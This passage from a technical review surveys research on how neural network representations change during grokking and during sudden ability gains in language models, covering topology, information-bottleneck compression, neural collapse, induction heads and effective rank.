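These averages include only the runs in which agreement appeared. With the answers in numerical order, it never appeared in 9 of the 20 runs for modulus 97. Listing the answers as powers also gives a higher score before training, which makes the fixed threshold easier to reach. When Sivasankar required the same rise from both orders, agreement still appeared first with the powers in at least 16 of 20 runs for each modulus. Changing how researchers read the activations can therefore turn a lead into a lag. Even a lead is weak evidence, because all 179 networks that grokked across these and Sivasankar's other tasks had memorised their training data first. Memorisation also had a longer average lead than the agreement between neurons.

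Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, looked for the ring that the numbers form in the embedding. They treated the embedding vectors as points and connected every pair closer than a chosen distance. As this distance grows, a ring of points joins into a loop, then connections across the middle fill it in. A loop's persistence is the range of distances over which it stays open. As their transformers generalised, the persistence of the strongest loop rose from about 0.08 to between 0.20 and 0.25.

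Tang and colleagues found that test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the shape of the embedding did. They saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, so this lag is only two checkpoints long. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports that the persistence of the loop spikes at the transition itself. The difference between the two results is too small to show whether the loop forms late.

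Tang and colleagues also estimated the local intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent directions in which neighbouring activation vectors differ. It rose to between 20 and 25 during memorisation, then fell to about 5 as the network generalised. Truong describes an earlier study by Brown and colleagues in which the intrinsic dimension of the last layer's activations rose briefly as generalisation began, then fell below its earlier level. Both studies measured the last layer, but on different tasks (modular addition and modular division). Together they show that a representation may be either expanding or contracting when accuracy starts to rise.

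### Information that changes form

A representation can also become harder to read without losing information. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) trained a small transformer to report how deeply nested each position was in a sequence of balanced brackets. Xu then fitted probes, which are separate models that predict the nesting depth from the transformer's activations. At grokking, a linear probe accounted for 98% of the variation in depth. Later in training it accounted for only 86%, but a small neural network used as a probe still accounted for 99%. The transformer had kept the information, but a linear probe could no longer read it as well.

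Xu tested whether weight decay caused this change by continuing training from a network that had already grokked:

| Weight decay after grokking | Test accuracy | Variation a linear probe explains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| Unchanged | 98.2% | 85.1% |
| Doubled | 98.5% | 70.9% |

Removing weight decay reversed the late change but barely affected accuracy. This is good evidence that weight decay caused the change, and that the network did not need the change to keep its ability over the period Xu tested. It is less clear that the network became more compact. The main direction in its representation of depth accounted for 34% of the variation, compared with 81% in a network that had only memorised, so the generalising network spread depth over *more* dimensions.

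Xu proposes that grokking marks a switch from learning to compression. The evidence comes from the "spectral edge", the direction in which the weights have recently moved most. In the bracket task, the gradient of the loss supplied about 98% of the movement along this direction before grokking. At grokking, weight decay supplied about 95%. The gradient's share was back up to 87% late in training, so the switch was temporary. In a second task, translating short commands into actions, weight decay also took over, and it remained dominant.

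*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracked the gap between the two largest singular values of an attention matrix on the same two tasks. The gap was still small at grokking and kept growing long afterwards. For modular arithmetic, the paper predicts a large gap *before* grokking, so even a single measure may change before grokking on one task and after it on another.

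### When the ability disappears again

Some networks lose the ability again if training continues, so the jump these dates mark is not always lasting. Prakash and Martin call this anti-grokking in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. They trained a three-layer network without weight decay to recognise handwritten digits. Test accuracy rose after about 100,000 steps and peaked at about a million. By ten million steps it had fallen to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They describe the fall as a collapse to chance, although chance for ten digits is 10%. A transformer trained on modular addition also stopped generalising.

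Their measurements suggest that compression can go too far. They fitted a power law to the large eigenvalues computed from each layer's weights. A lower exponent means that very large eigenvalues are more common, so a few directions tend to dominate the layer. In the digit network, the average exponent fell from 4.0 before generalisation to 2.9 near peak test accuracy and 1.1 after test accuracy collapsed. In the modular addition transformer, however, the exponent rose during the collapse.

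Prakash and Martin also shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which should leave a spectrum like that of a random matrix. After the collapse, many shuffled matrices still had abnormally large eigenvalues, a sign that a few entries had become extremely large. The weight norm and several other common measures tracked the original jump but did not detect the collapse.

### Which claims about timing hold up

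The best-supported claim is that a network's internal structure keeps changing after the jump. Truong found this with effective rank and two other measures of how evenly a matrix uses its directions, in both plain networks and transformers. The late changes in Xu's probes and in the attention matrices also support this, though they don't measure rank. A grokking network can therefore generalise before it reaches its most compact form.

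The evidence does not support the claim that compression comes first. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the only large fall in rank before accuracy began to rise was the early decay, which also happened in networks that never generalised. The agreement between neurons that Sivasankar measured can come before the jump, but it shows that structure is forming, not that the network is getting smaller.

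Whether compression coincides with the jump depends on the network and the measure. In the transformers, compression overlapped with the rise in accuracy, so its early part could have contributed to generalisation. In Mehendale and Chopra's simpler network, effective rank fell too late to contribute. The exact lags are hard to compare across studies because Truong did not measure loops or intrinsic dimension in the same runs as rank.

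## What is left of the information bottleneck account?

The idea that a network first fits its data and then compresses it predates research on grokking. It comes from the information bottleneck, a theory that measures a representation by the information it holds about the input. Two recent accounts of grokking build on it, although researchers have disputed the main evidence for it since 2017.

The theory relies on mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. For an input X and its representation Z,

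I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X)

where H(Z) is the entropy of the representation and H(Z|X) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows the input. If Y is the correct label, the best representation is the one that minimises

I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

The first term penalises every bit about the input, and the second rewards every bit about the label. The number β sets the exchange rate between them. Suppose that there are 4,096 equally likely inputs, half of them labelled "yes" and half "no", and that β is 5:

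| Representation | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every input | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| One value for "yes" and one for "no" | 1 bit | 1 bit | −4 |
| Different for every input | 12 bits | 1 bit | 7 |

The second representation is best because it keeps the label and nothing else. If β were below 1, the penalty for keeping the label would exceed the benefit, and the first representation would be best.

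*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) proposed analysing deep networks in this way. A layer receives the input only through the layer before it, so it can't hold more information about the input or the label than that layer does. Researchers plot each layer as a point on the information plane, with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;Y) on the vertical, and follow its path during training.

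### The 2017 experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, plotted these paths for a small network. Its inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits, each with one of two labels. The layers narrowed from 12 units at the input to 2 at the output, and the hidden units used tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. To estimate the information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and replaced each activation with the number of its bin.

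The paths had two phases. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about both the input and the label. In a much longer compression phase, they lost information about the input while keeping most of what they held about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that the second phase is what makes deep networks generalise.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of training, which computes each step from a small random sample of the data. Early on, different samples move the weights in similar directions. Once the network fits the data, the differences between steps become larger than the average step, and the weights drift randomly among settings with a low training error. They claimed that this drift erases details of the input. Compression did not always help, because it also removed information about the label when they trained on only 5% of the inputs.

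### Where the measured fall comes from

An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. H(Z|X) is therefore zero, and I(X;Z) equals H(Z). If all 4,096 inputs produce different activations, H(Z) is log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, explain that the activations are practically certain to differ in randomly initialised networks whose activation function, like tanh, never gives two different numbers the same output. The true value therefore stays at 12 bits throughout training. With continuous inputs it is usually infinite, which is no more useful for detecting compression.

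Any measured fall below 12 bits must come from binning. Each of the 30 bins is about 0.067 wide, so activations of 0.94 and 0.99 count as the same value. The two values remain distinct in the network, and a later layer could amplify the difference.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, show how this creates a compression phase. They consider a single tanh unit that multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight w. With a large weight, most activations are close to −1 or 1, where tanh is almost flat, and they fall into the two end bins:

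| Weight w | Share of inputs in the two end bins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 100 | 99% |

As the weight w grows from zero, the activations first spread over more bins and the measured information rises. It then falls towards 1 bit, because the bins then show little more than whether the input was positive or negative. Weights usually grow as a network learns to classify, so a tanh network can appear to compress even if it discards no information.

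The more common ReLU unit outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its output has no upper limit, so large activations don't pile up in one bin. When Saxe and colleagues repeated the 2017 experiment with ReLU units and 100 bins, the information about the input rose in every hidden layer and never fell. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU networks when they trained them on images of handwritten digits and estimated the information in a different way.

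They also studied linear networks, for which they could calculate the information exactly after assuming a fixed amount of noise in the activations. Together, their experiments produced every combination of compression and generalisation:

| Information about the input | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Fell late in training | tanh network in the original set-up | tanh network trained on 30% of the data |
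| Did not fall | ReLU network; linear network | linear network with about as many examples as inputs |

In these experiments, compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. Compression didn't require random sampling, because tanh networks compressed just as much when every training step used the whole dataset. Saxe and colleagues also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Random wandering describes how the weights could vary between training runs, but the information in a representation depends on how well a single network separates its inputs.

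### Replies and concessions

During the public review of Saxe and colleagues' paper, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby accused the critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases, according to Lorenzen and colleagues. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression in ReLU networks. Noshad and colleagues then found both phases in the disputed ReLU network, using their own estimator. Lorenzen and colleagues list 21 studies, drawing partly on a review by Geiger. Six observed compression, six did not, and nine had mixed results.

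One way to resolve the dispute is to make the noise part of the network. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) added random noise to the activations, which makes the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) stresses that the noise was present during training, so the network had to work with it.

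In these noisy networks, the information about the input fell when the representations of inputs from the same class moved closer together. Suppose all 4,096 activation vectors start far apart compared with the noise. The noisy vector still identifies the input, so it carries close to 12 bits. If the vectors then gather into two distant clusters, each much narrower than the noise, the noisy vector identifies only the cluster, which is 1 bit. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that binning had also been measuring clustering. The 2017 experiment had therefore detected a change in how the activations were arranged, with no loss of information. Goldfeld and colleagues also doubt that this clustering causes generalisation.

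Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks whose activations could take only 256 values, so they could count the distinct states of each layer and calculate the information exactly instead of estimating it. They repeated the 2017 task 50 times with tanh units and 50 times with ReLU units. The output layer went through both phases with either type of unit, but the only hidden layer that compressed was the last one in the tanh network.

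Compression in the output layer is unsurprising because a confident classifier gives nearly the same output for every input of a class. In the hidden layers, the compression phase depends on the network's design. On handwritten digits, Lorenzen and colleagues found some compression in ReLU layers when they forced the information through a two-unit layer, which limited accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but nearly all their layers kept every input distinct, so the information plane showed no compression in those layers. Good performance on this task evidently didn't require hidden layers to discard information.

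The critics conceded some points. Saxe and colleagues accept that a network may need to suppress irrelevant inputs. They trained a linear network on 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, and its information about the irrelevant ones eventually fell. But this happened while the network was still fitting the relevant inputs, and its total information about the input did not fall. They also accept that binned information could be a useful measure even if it isn't the true mutual information. Shwartz-Ziv's 2022 dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, includes both the 2017 paper and a later study with Alemi of infinitely wide networks, which is one of the six studies that observed no compression. Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that binning did not create the original tanh result, but that the critics were right about ReLU networks.

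The general claim that deep networks generalise because they enter a compression phase has been refuted. A narrower claim could still be true, namely that representations of inputs from the same class cluster late in training and that this helps some networks generalise.

### Two phases in grokking

Grokking is a natural test of the narrower claim, because fitting and generalising happen at different times. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (de Mello Koch and Ghosh, 2025) proposes that all deep networks first fit a curve to the data and then slowly discard detail. It compares the second phase to the renormalisation group, a method in physics for describing a system at increasingly coarse scales.

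In one experiment, two-layer transformers were trained for a million steps without weight decay, either on modular division or on combining rearrangements of five objects. In the division task, training error fell to zero after about 5,000 steps. The network's information about the input began to fall at about the same time and levelled off near step 100,000, when test accuracy reached its maximum. In the rearrangement task, the information began to fall only around step 100,000, as the network started to generalise, and levelled off several hundred thousand steps later.

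In both tasks, the fall in information therefore overlapped with the rise in test accuracy. De Mello Koch and Ghosh also report that the test error rose and then began its final decline when the information started to fall. This is hardly separate evidence, because test error and test accuracy describe the same performance. Two tasks are also little evidence for a claim about deep learning in general. The measurement problem remains too, because a deterministic transformer that keeps its inputs distinct loses no information. The measured fall therefore probably reflects clustering here as well.

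De Mello Koch and Ghosh suggest that standard training doesn't directly optimise the second phase and may therefore prolong it unnecessarily, but they don't explain what determines how long it lasts.

### Neural collapse

*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) offers an explanation based directly on clustering. Neural collapse is a pattern that often appears late in classifier training. In the last layer before the output, the activation vectors of each class move towards their average, and the class averages become equally distant from one another. The output weights line up with these averages.

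Sakamoto and Sato focus on the within-class variance V, the average squared distance between an activation vector and the mean of its class. They first divide all the vectors by the length of the longest one, so rescaling the whole representation doesn't change V. V covers all possible inputs, including those outside the training set.

Their first theorem limits the test error. Take two classes, and let m be the distance from the average of one class to the boundary between them. If the average is on the correct side, the chance of misclassifying an input from that class is at most

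V / (V + m²)

With more classes, the limits for the different wrong answers add up.

The second theorem limits the surplus information, which is what the representation reveals about the input beyond the label. Sakamoto and Sato add noise with variance σ² in each direction to the rescaled vectors to make the information finite. The surplus is then at most V / 2σ², measured in natural units of about 1.44 bits each. Suppose that m is 0.5 and σ is 0.1:

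| Within-class variance V | Limit on the error | Limit on the surplus information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 18 bits |
| 0.05 | 17% | 3.6 bits |
| 0.01 | 3.8% | 0.7 bits |

Tighter clusters lower both limits, so a fall in V could explain why generalisation and compression appear together. It may also explain why Sakamoto and Sato found compression in ReLU networks when Saxe and colleagues did not. If the noise has a fixed size, it matters less as activations grow, so the measured information rises. Sakamoto and Sato scale the noise with the activations, so growth alone doesn't change the measured information.

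Their third main result concerns timing. The time needed to fit the training data is proportional to 1/η, where η is the size of the training steps. The time needed for the variance within the training classes to become small is proportional to 1/(λη), where λ is the strength of weight decay. With λ = 0.01, the second time is about 100 times the first, ignoring constants and logarithms. Weaker weight decay would then mean a longer delay before generalisation.

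Sakamoto and Sato tested this on handwritten digits with a four-layer ReLU network. They enlarged its initial weights eightfold to produce grokking. Before the network generalised, it separated the training images well, but unseen images of the same digit were widely scattered. The variance within the training classes then fell as test accuracy rose, and both changes came earlier with stronger weight decay. The surplus information also fell, although with the strongest weight decay it lagged slightly behind the variance. The information result is less secure because some of the estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true value.

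### What an upper bound leaves open

The theorems set only an upper limit on the test error. If V is small enough compared with m², the error must be low, but a large V doesn't imply a high error, because a class may be spread widely in directions parallel to the boundary, where the spread causes no errors. In the table above, a variance of 0.25 allows an error of 50% but is also compatible with no errors. The theorems therefore show that tight clusters are sufficient for generalisation, but not that they are necessary. Similarly, a falling upper limit on the surplus information doesn't prove that the information itself is falling.

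The timing result has the same weakness. It gives a time by which the variance in the training data must have become small, but the variance could fall much earlier. The theorem is therefore consistent with a long delay but doesn't prove that one will occur. It also assumes a squared loss, smooth activation functions, layers that narrow in a particular way and special initial weights. The experiments used ReLU units and other settings that don't meet these assumptions.

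The variance can also differ between training data and new data. Sakamoto and Sato prove that the two variances become close as the number of examples per class grows, but their bound on the difference also grows with the complexity of the network. This difference is the central problem in grokking, because a memorising network may cluster its training examples and still scatter unseen ones.

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) encouraged collapse in some networks and suppressed it in others, and found that both groups generalised equally well. In a transformer that grokked on modular arithmetic, their measure of collapse began to fall while the network was still memorising. Flatness, a measure of how little the loss changes when the weights change, improved only when generalisation began. Training that discouraged flatness delayed generalisation,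 even in image networks that do not normally grok. Han and colleagues also prove that collapse leads to flatness under standard assumptions, which would make collapse one of several routes to generalisation.

Sakamoto and Sato reply that the early fall comes from how collapse is measured. The measure divides the variance within classes by the squared distance between class averages. If that distance triples while the variance stays the same, the measure falls to a ninth of its value. Class averages move apart as a network fits its training data, so the measure can fall before the clusters tighten.

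That explains the timing well, but it doesn't account for the networks that generalised with collapse suppressed. Those networks may have kept their averages close together without widening their clusters, in which case the experiment did not test the variance in the theorems. If it did test that variance, the result would refute the claim that collapse explains grokking in general, but not the theorems, which don't imply that collapse is necessary.

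### Slow compression in language models

The experiments so far used small networks, and most of them trained on the same examples many times. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in large language models, which usually see each text only once. Sorting every activation into bins would need too much memory for such models, so they used a faster method called the soft-entropy estimator:

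1. Rescale every activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
2. Choose 100 random directions as reference points.
3. Divide each vector among the reference points, giving larger shares to those in similar directions.
4. Average the shares over all vectors in a layer and calculate their entropy.
5. Repeat the calculation for the vectors that belong to each particular input, and subtract the average entropy of these groups from the total.

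The difference is large when the vectors for each input always point in their own direction, because the groups then have low entropy, and it is zero when the groups overlap completely. Conklin and colleagues average the result over all layers and scale it so that the highest possible entropy is 1.

The true input to a language model is all of the preceding text, and most long passages occur only once. Conklin and colleagues therefore use shorter pieces of text instead. At the token level, I(X;Z) measures how much information the activations carry about the current token, and I(Z;Y) how much they carry about the next one. A token occurs in many contexts, so its vectors form a cloud instead of a single point. This avoids the trivial result of the 12-bit task, but the values still depend on the estimator's resolution. Using 50 reference points instead of 100 changed the values but not the overall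 pattern.

Conklin and colleagues used 10,000 passages of web text to track OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, during pretraining. Information about the next token rose first, in an expansion phase. Then, as the loss began to flatten, information about the current token slowly declined while information about the next token held steady. This second phase took up most of pretraining.

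They call the ratio I(Z;Y) / I(X;Z) the model's optimality and treat 1 as its upper bound, since a representation Z cannot contain more information about the output Y than about the input X. OLMo2 7B slowly approached this bound. But the bound strictly applies only when X is the whole input. A model can use earlier words to predict the next token, so its activations could contain more information about the next token than about the current one. A ratio close to 1 at the token level is therefore weaker evidence of optimal compression than it seems.

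The information about the current token could also have fallen partly because the model was using more of its representation for context. That can't explain everything, because information about sequences of three and four tokens also fell late in training. With these longer sequences, however, the model also lost information about the text that followed, so some of what it discarded was relevant.

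Compression was weaker in smaller models. OLMo2 32B followed a similar path to the 7B model, but the 1B model expanded, then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the bound. SmolLM2 1.7B, from another family, also failed to approach the bound. Size alone doesn't determine whether a model compresses, since Pythia 1.4B compressed while Pythia 6.9B was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model was undertrained. Both Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for OLMo2 1B.

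Finally, Conklin and colleagues compared 47 finished models with their average scores on six benchmarks, using rank correlations:

| Measure | Correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 |
| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two answers people prefer | 0.76 |

Models closer to the bound tended to perform better, except at following instructions, where the correlation with optimality was only 0.07. A correlation of 0.52 accounts for about 27% of the variation in rank. The models differed in their training data and methods, either of which could affect both compression and performance, so the comparison doesn't show that a model improves when it compresses.

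It also cannot show when a gain happened, because it includes only finished models. The OLMo2 7B checkpoints do cover training, but they show gradual compression through most of the run, whereas a sudden gain takes up only a small part of one. Any ability that appeared late would coincide with this compression whether or not the two were connected. Brief changes related to a single ability might still exist, but an average over every layer and 10,000 general passages would probably hide them.

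## What happens inside language models when an ability appears?

A brief change tied to a single ability is easier to find if researchers know which part of the network to watch. Chen and colleagues watched BERT's attention heads, because some heads specialise in grammar once the model is trained. One head may link nouns to their adjectives, and another may link verbs to their objects.

Chen and colleagues tracked this specialisation using news articles with known grammatical links between words. For each word, they took a head's prediction of the linked word to be the other word with which that word shares the most attention. They picked the best head for each type of link and calculated how often its predictions were right. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do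 respect himself". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

During BERT's steep drop in loss, the attention score rose sharply first, followed by BLiMP accuracy. Most tasks in GLUE, a set of language tests for which the model gets some extra training, also improved sharply at the first rise. Accuracy on some BLiMP sets fell at that point, and most of the sets improved at the second rise.

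### Measuring dimension from two neighbours

Chen and colleagues also tracked the intrinsic dimension of the representations. Their estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances from each activation vector to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. If the vectors are spread evenly at this small scale over d dimensions, then

P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x^(−d)

Half of the points on a line have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest. The share falls to a quarter on a plane and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. TwoNN estimates the dimension d by finding the value that best fits the observed ratios of these two distances.

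The intrinsic dimension can differ greatly from the effective rank. A long curve that winds through a hundred dimensions can have an effective rank close to 100, but its intrinsic dimension is 1, because a point on the curve can move only forwards or backwards.

In BERT, the intrinsic dimension fell for most of training. It fell steeply just before the first break, rose between the two breaks, and fell again after the second, as grammar improved. Chen and colleagues interpret the rise as a memorisation phase and the later fall as the compression phase of the information bottleneck account. But the dimension had already been falling before the first break, so the later fall resumes the usual trend, and the unusual change near the gain in grammar is the rise that preceded it.

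Two other measures of complexity are weaker evidence for either reading. Chen and colleagues estimate the Fisher information from the squared length of the loss gradient. This estimate also rose sharply between the breaks and then declined, but it may add little, because a large gradient is expected when the loss is dropping steeply. The weight norm rose throughout training.

### Suppressing the attention structure

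The order of the breaks doesn't show that grammatical ability depends on the attention structure. Chen and colleagues also found no correlation between the attention score and BLiMP accuracy across 25 BERT models trained from different random starting points, which gave a reason to doubt that dependence.

They therefore changed the training objective:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

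For each linked pair, the added term uses the largest attention weight that any head gives to the link. A positive λ penalises this attention and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ promotes it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

| Training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
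| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither break was clearly visible. This is good evidence that the sudden gain in grammar depends on the attention structure or something closely tied to it. But the suppressed models still scored 17 percentage points above the 0.50 accuracy expected from guessing, compared with 24 points for ordinary models. Chen and colleagues accept that the models eventually learn other ways to represent some of the grammar.

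Promoting the structure did not improve grammar either. The model may need only a certain amount of the structure, which would also explain the lack of correlation across the 25 models.

Briefly suppressing the structure made it appear sooner once the penalty was gone, and gave a slightly lower loss, although this advantage faded with longer training. When the suppression continued, the models' loss had a separate break at about step 6,000, apparently because they had learned to use distant words in place of nearby grammar. Chen and colleagues got their worst models when they removed the penalty during this break. When they removed it much later, the attention structure never formed abruptly.

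A jump can thus depend on what the network learned before it. But the experiment changes the attention without separately controlling the dimension of the representations, so it does not show whether the expansion between the breaks contributed to the gain.

### How induction heads form

BERT fills in missing words, whereas most current language models predict the next token. In those models, the best-known structure linked to a sudden gain is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text. Suppose that a model splits the surname "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears a second time, an induction head helps the model predict "urs". This takes two attention heads in different layers:

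1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head adds information about each token to the position that follows it. The position of "urs" now also holds the information that "D" came just before.
2. When the model reaches the second "D", the induction head looks for an earlier position that followed a "D". It finds "urs" and raises the probability of that token.

The method works even for a name that never occurred in the training data, so it is a simple form of in-context learning, the use of earlier text to make better predictions.

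Hoogland and colleagues followed the formation of these heads in a two-layer transformer with about 3 million weights and no components between the attention layers. They estimated the LLC, the measure of model complexity from singular learning theory, throughout training and split the run wherever the curve levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model during each stage:

| Stage | Steps | What the model learned | LLC |
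|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which | Rose |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three and four tokens | Rose |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads strengthened | Fell |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed | Rose |
| LM5 | From 17,000 | No major change found | Noisy |

The in-context learning score was the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. A more negative score means the model benefits more from the extra text. The score fell as the induction heads formed in LM4.

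The model therefore became simpler while the first half of the mechanism was strengthening, but more complex when the second half formed and the ability appeared. BERT showed a similar pattern, with a contraction before the attention structure formed and an expansion before its grammar improved. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the LLC describes the weights and TwoNN describes the activations.

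The rises in LM1, LM2 and LM4 fit the free energy formula, which predicts that a model becomes more complex when it learns something that lowers its training loss. The fall in LM3 is harder to explain. Hoogland and colleagues suggest it may come from interactions between heads, but they did not identify a mechanism.

The first four stages appeared in all five runs, each with a different random starting point. Their exact boundaries depend on how much the researchers smooth the curve and how far apart the checkpoints are. Preparation for the induction heads also spans more than one stage, since the relevant heads began to work together in LM2, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs had measurably changed. In the published version of the paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland et al. call the results "suggestive evidence" of a link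 between the LLC and development.

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a smaller transformer on a task that requires in-context learning. Each sequence lists inputs and outputs related by a hidden linear rule, and the network has to predict the output for a new input. The rule changes from one sequence to the next, so the network can work it out only from the examples in that sequence.

The network ignored the examples for the first 1,000 steps. It learned to use them between steps 1,000 and 40,000, while the LLC rose, so the ability came with growing complexity. From step 40,000 to 320,000, the LLC fell substantially. Many of the weights in the network's final normalisation component went to zero, and its predictions came to depend on only a few dimensions. This simplification made the network worse on sequences with unusually large inputs, though it kept improving on typical ones.

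### Three phases of pretraining

The models discussed so far are small by current standards. Li and colleagues found the collapse, expansion and contraction of representations in much larger ones, OLMo and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. The pattern appeared in the intermediate layers as well as the last.

The collapse happened while the training procedure was gradually increasing its step size. An early checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B mostly repeated itself, regardless of the preceding text. Li and colleagues call the collapse "warmup", the two- to threefold expansion that followed "entropy-seeking", and the final contraction "compression-seeking".

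Li and colleagues compared the Pythia models' predictions with those of a simple lookup method to find out what the models learned in each phase. The method searches the training data for the longest match to the end of the current text and predicts whatever followed that match. On questions from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, 72% of the matches were at most four tokens long, so the method captures mostly short-range patterns. Agreement between the models and the lookup method rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then stayed level or fell slightly.

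Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice test of school science, improved during both the expansion and the contraction. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed low for longer, then rose suddenly at about the time agreement with the lookup method peaked, so most of its improvement came during the contraction. Li and colleagues suggest that the contraction helps models use longer stretches of text, which these questions require.

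That is one possible explanation. Unlike SciQ, TriviaQA requires the model to produce the answer itself, often over several tokens, so all-or-nothing scoring could make steady progress look sudden. A later gain on TriviaQA could also come from facts that are rare in the training data and take longer to learn.

In the six models tested, SciQ accuracy was negatively correlated with effective rank over training (−0.62 to −0.89). But accuracy also rose during the expansion, when effective rank was rising, so better answers do not always require a lower rank. Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational".

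### Why the representations may contract

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a simple linear network that sorts inputs into classes, which stand in for tokens. The network first separates the most common classes. Its representations then expand as it becomes more confident about those classes. It learns the rare classes later, and because it has fewer dimensions than classes, it has to reuse directions. The strongest direction grows fastest, which lowers the effective rank.

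The contraction disappeared when all the classes were equally common, when the network had about as many dimensions as classes, or when a squared error replaced the usual loss for language models. The first two cases don't apply to real language models, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions.

Li and colleagues prove that each singular value grows at a rate proportional to its own size. If this were the only effect, all of them would grow by the same factor and the effective rank would stay the same. For the effective rank to fall, the strongest direction must grow by a larger factor than the others, as it did in the simulation.

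The simple network shows that the effective rank of activations can fall while a network is learning more distinctions. The rank fell because variation became less evenly spread across directions, not because the network discarded any. If the same happens in language models, the contraction is a side effect of fitting many rare tokens into limited space.

### Where the useful information is

An experiment on SciQ gives another reason to be careful about what the contraction means. Li and colleagues found the directions along which a model's representations varied most, then either removed these directions or kept only them:

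| Model | Unchanged | Only top 10 kept | Top 10 removed | Only top 50 kept | Top 50 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.225 | 0.849 | 0.318 | 0.835 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.966 | 0.308 | 0.970 |

SciQ has four options per question, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. Pythia-1B did no better than that with only its top ten directions, but removing those ten instead did not lower its accuracy. The information needed to answer the questions was therefore available in the many weaker directions.

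Li and colleagues conclude that the models need the full range of directions. The results support a narrower conclusion, because the models evidently did not need the top ten, or even the top fifty, directions to answer these questions. Other tasks might depend on those directions.

The effective rank is most sensitive to the directions that carry the most variation. When it falls, those directions carry a larger share of the variation, but the model can do without them on SciQ. The useful information could therefore stay spread over hundreds of weaker directions during a contraction. The experiment used one set of weights per model, so it doesn't show whether the information moved as the contraction happened.

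### Opposite effects after pretraining

Developers usually continue to train a language model after pretraining, and the type of training affects whether the representations expand or contract. Li and colleagues followed a Llama model with 8 billion weights through three steps of the Tülu 3.1 training recipe:

| Training | What the model learns from | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to instructions | Rose |
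| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of answers, one of which people preferred | Rose |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems | Fell |

The effect of reinforcement learning on ability depends on how many attempts the model gets. Li and colleagues tested the model on problems from a school mathematics competition and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was right. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems than before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. It found some solutions more reliably but was less likely to find others. Li and colleagues link this smaller variety of solutions to the contraction.

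They suggest that the expansion during supervised fine-tuning helps a model store specific examples but makes it perform somewhat worse on other data. They tested this by fine-tuning OLMo-2 1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Later checkpoints did better on data like the fine-tuning examples, but no better or slightly worse on a different set of instructions. Those checkpoints had also seen far more text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a higher effective rank.

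The three steps differed in data as well as objective, and they were applied to one model in a fixed order. The results are still evidence against a general link between improvement and contraction, because training the model to follow instructions expanded its representations.

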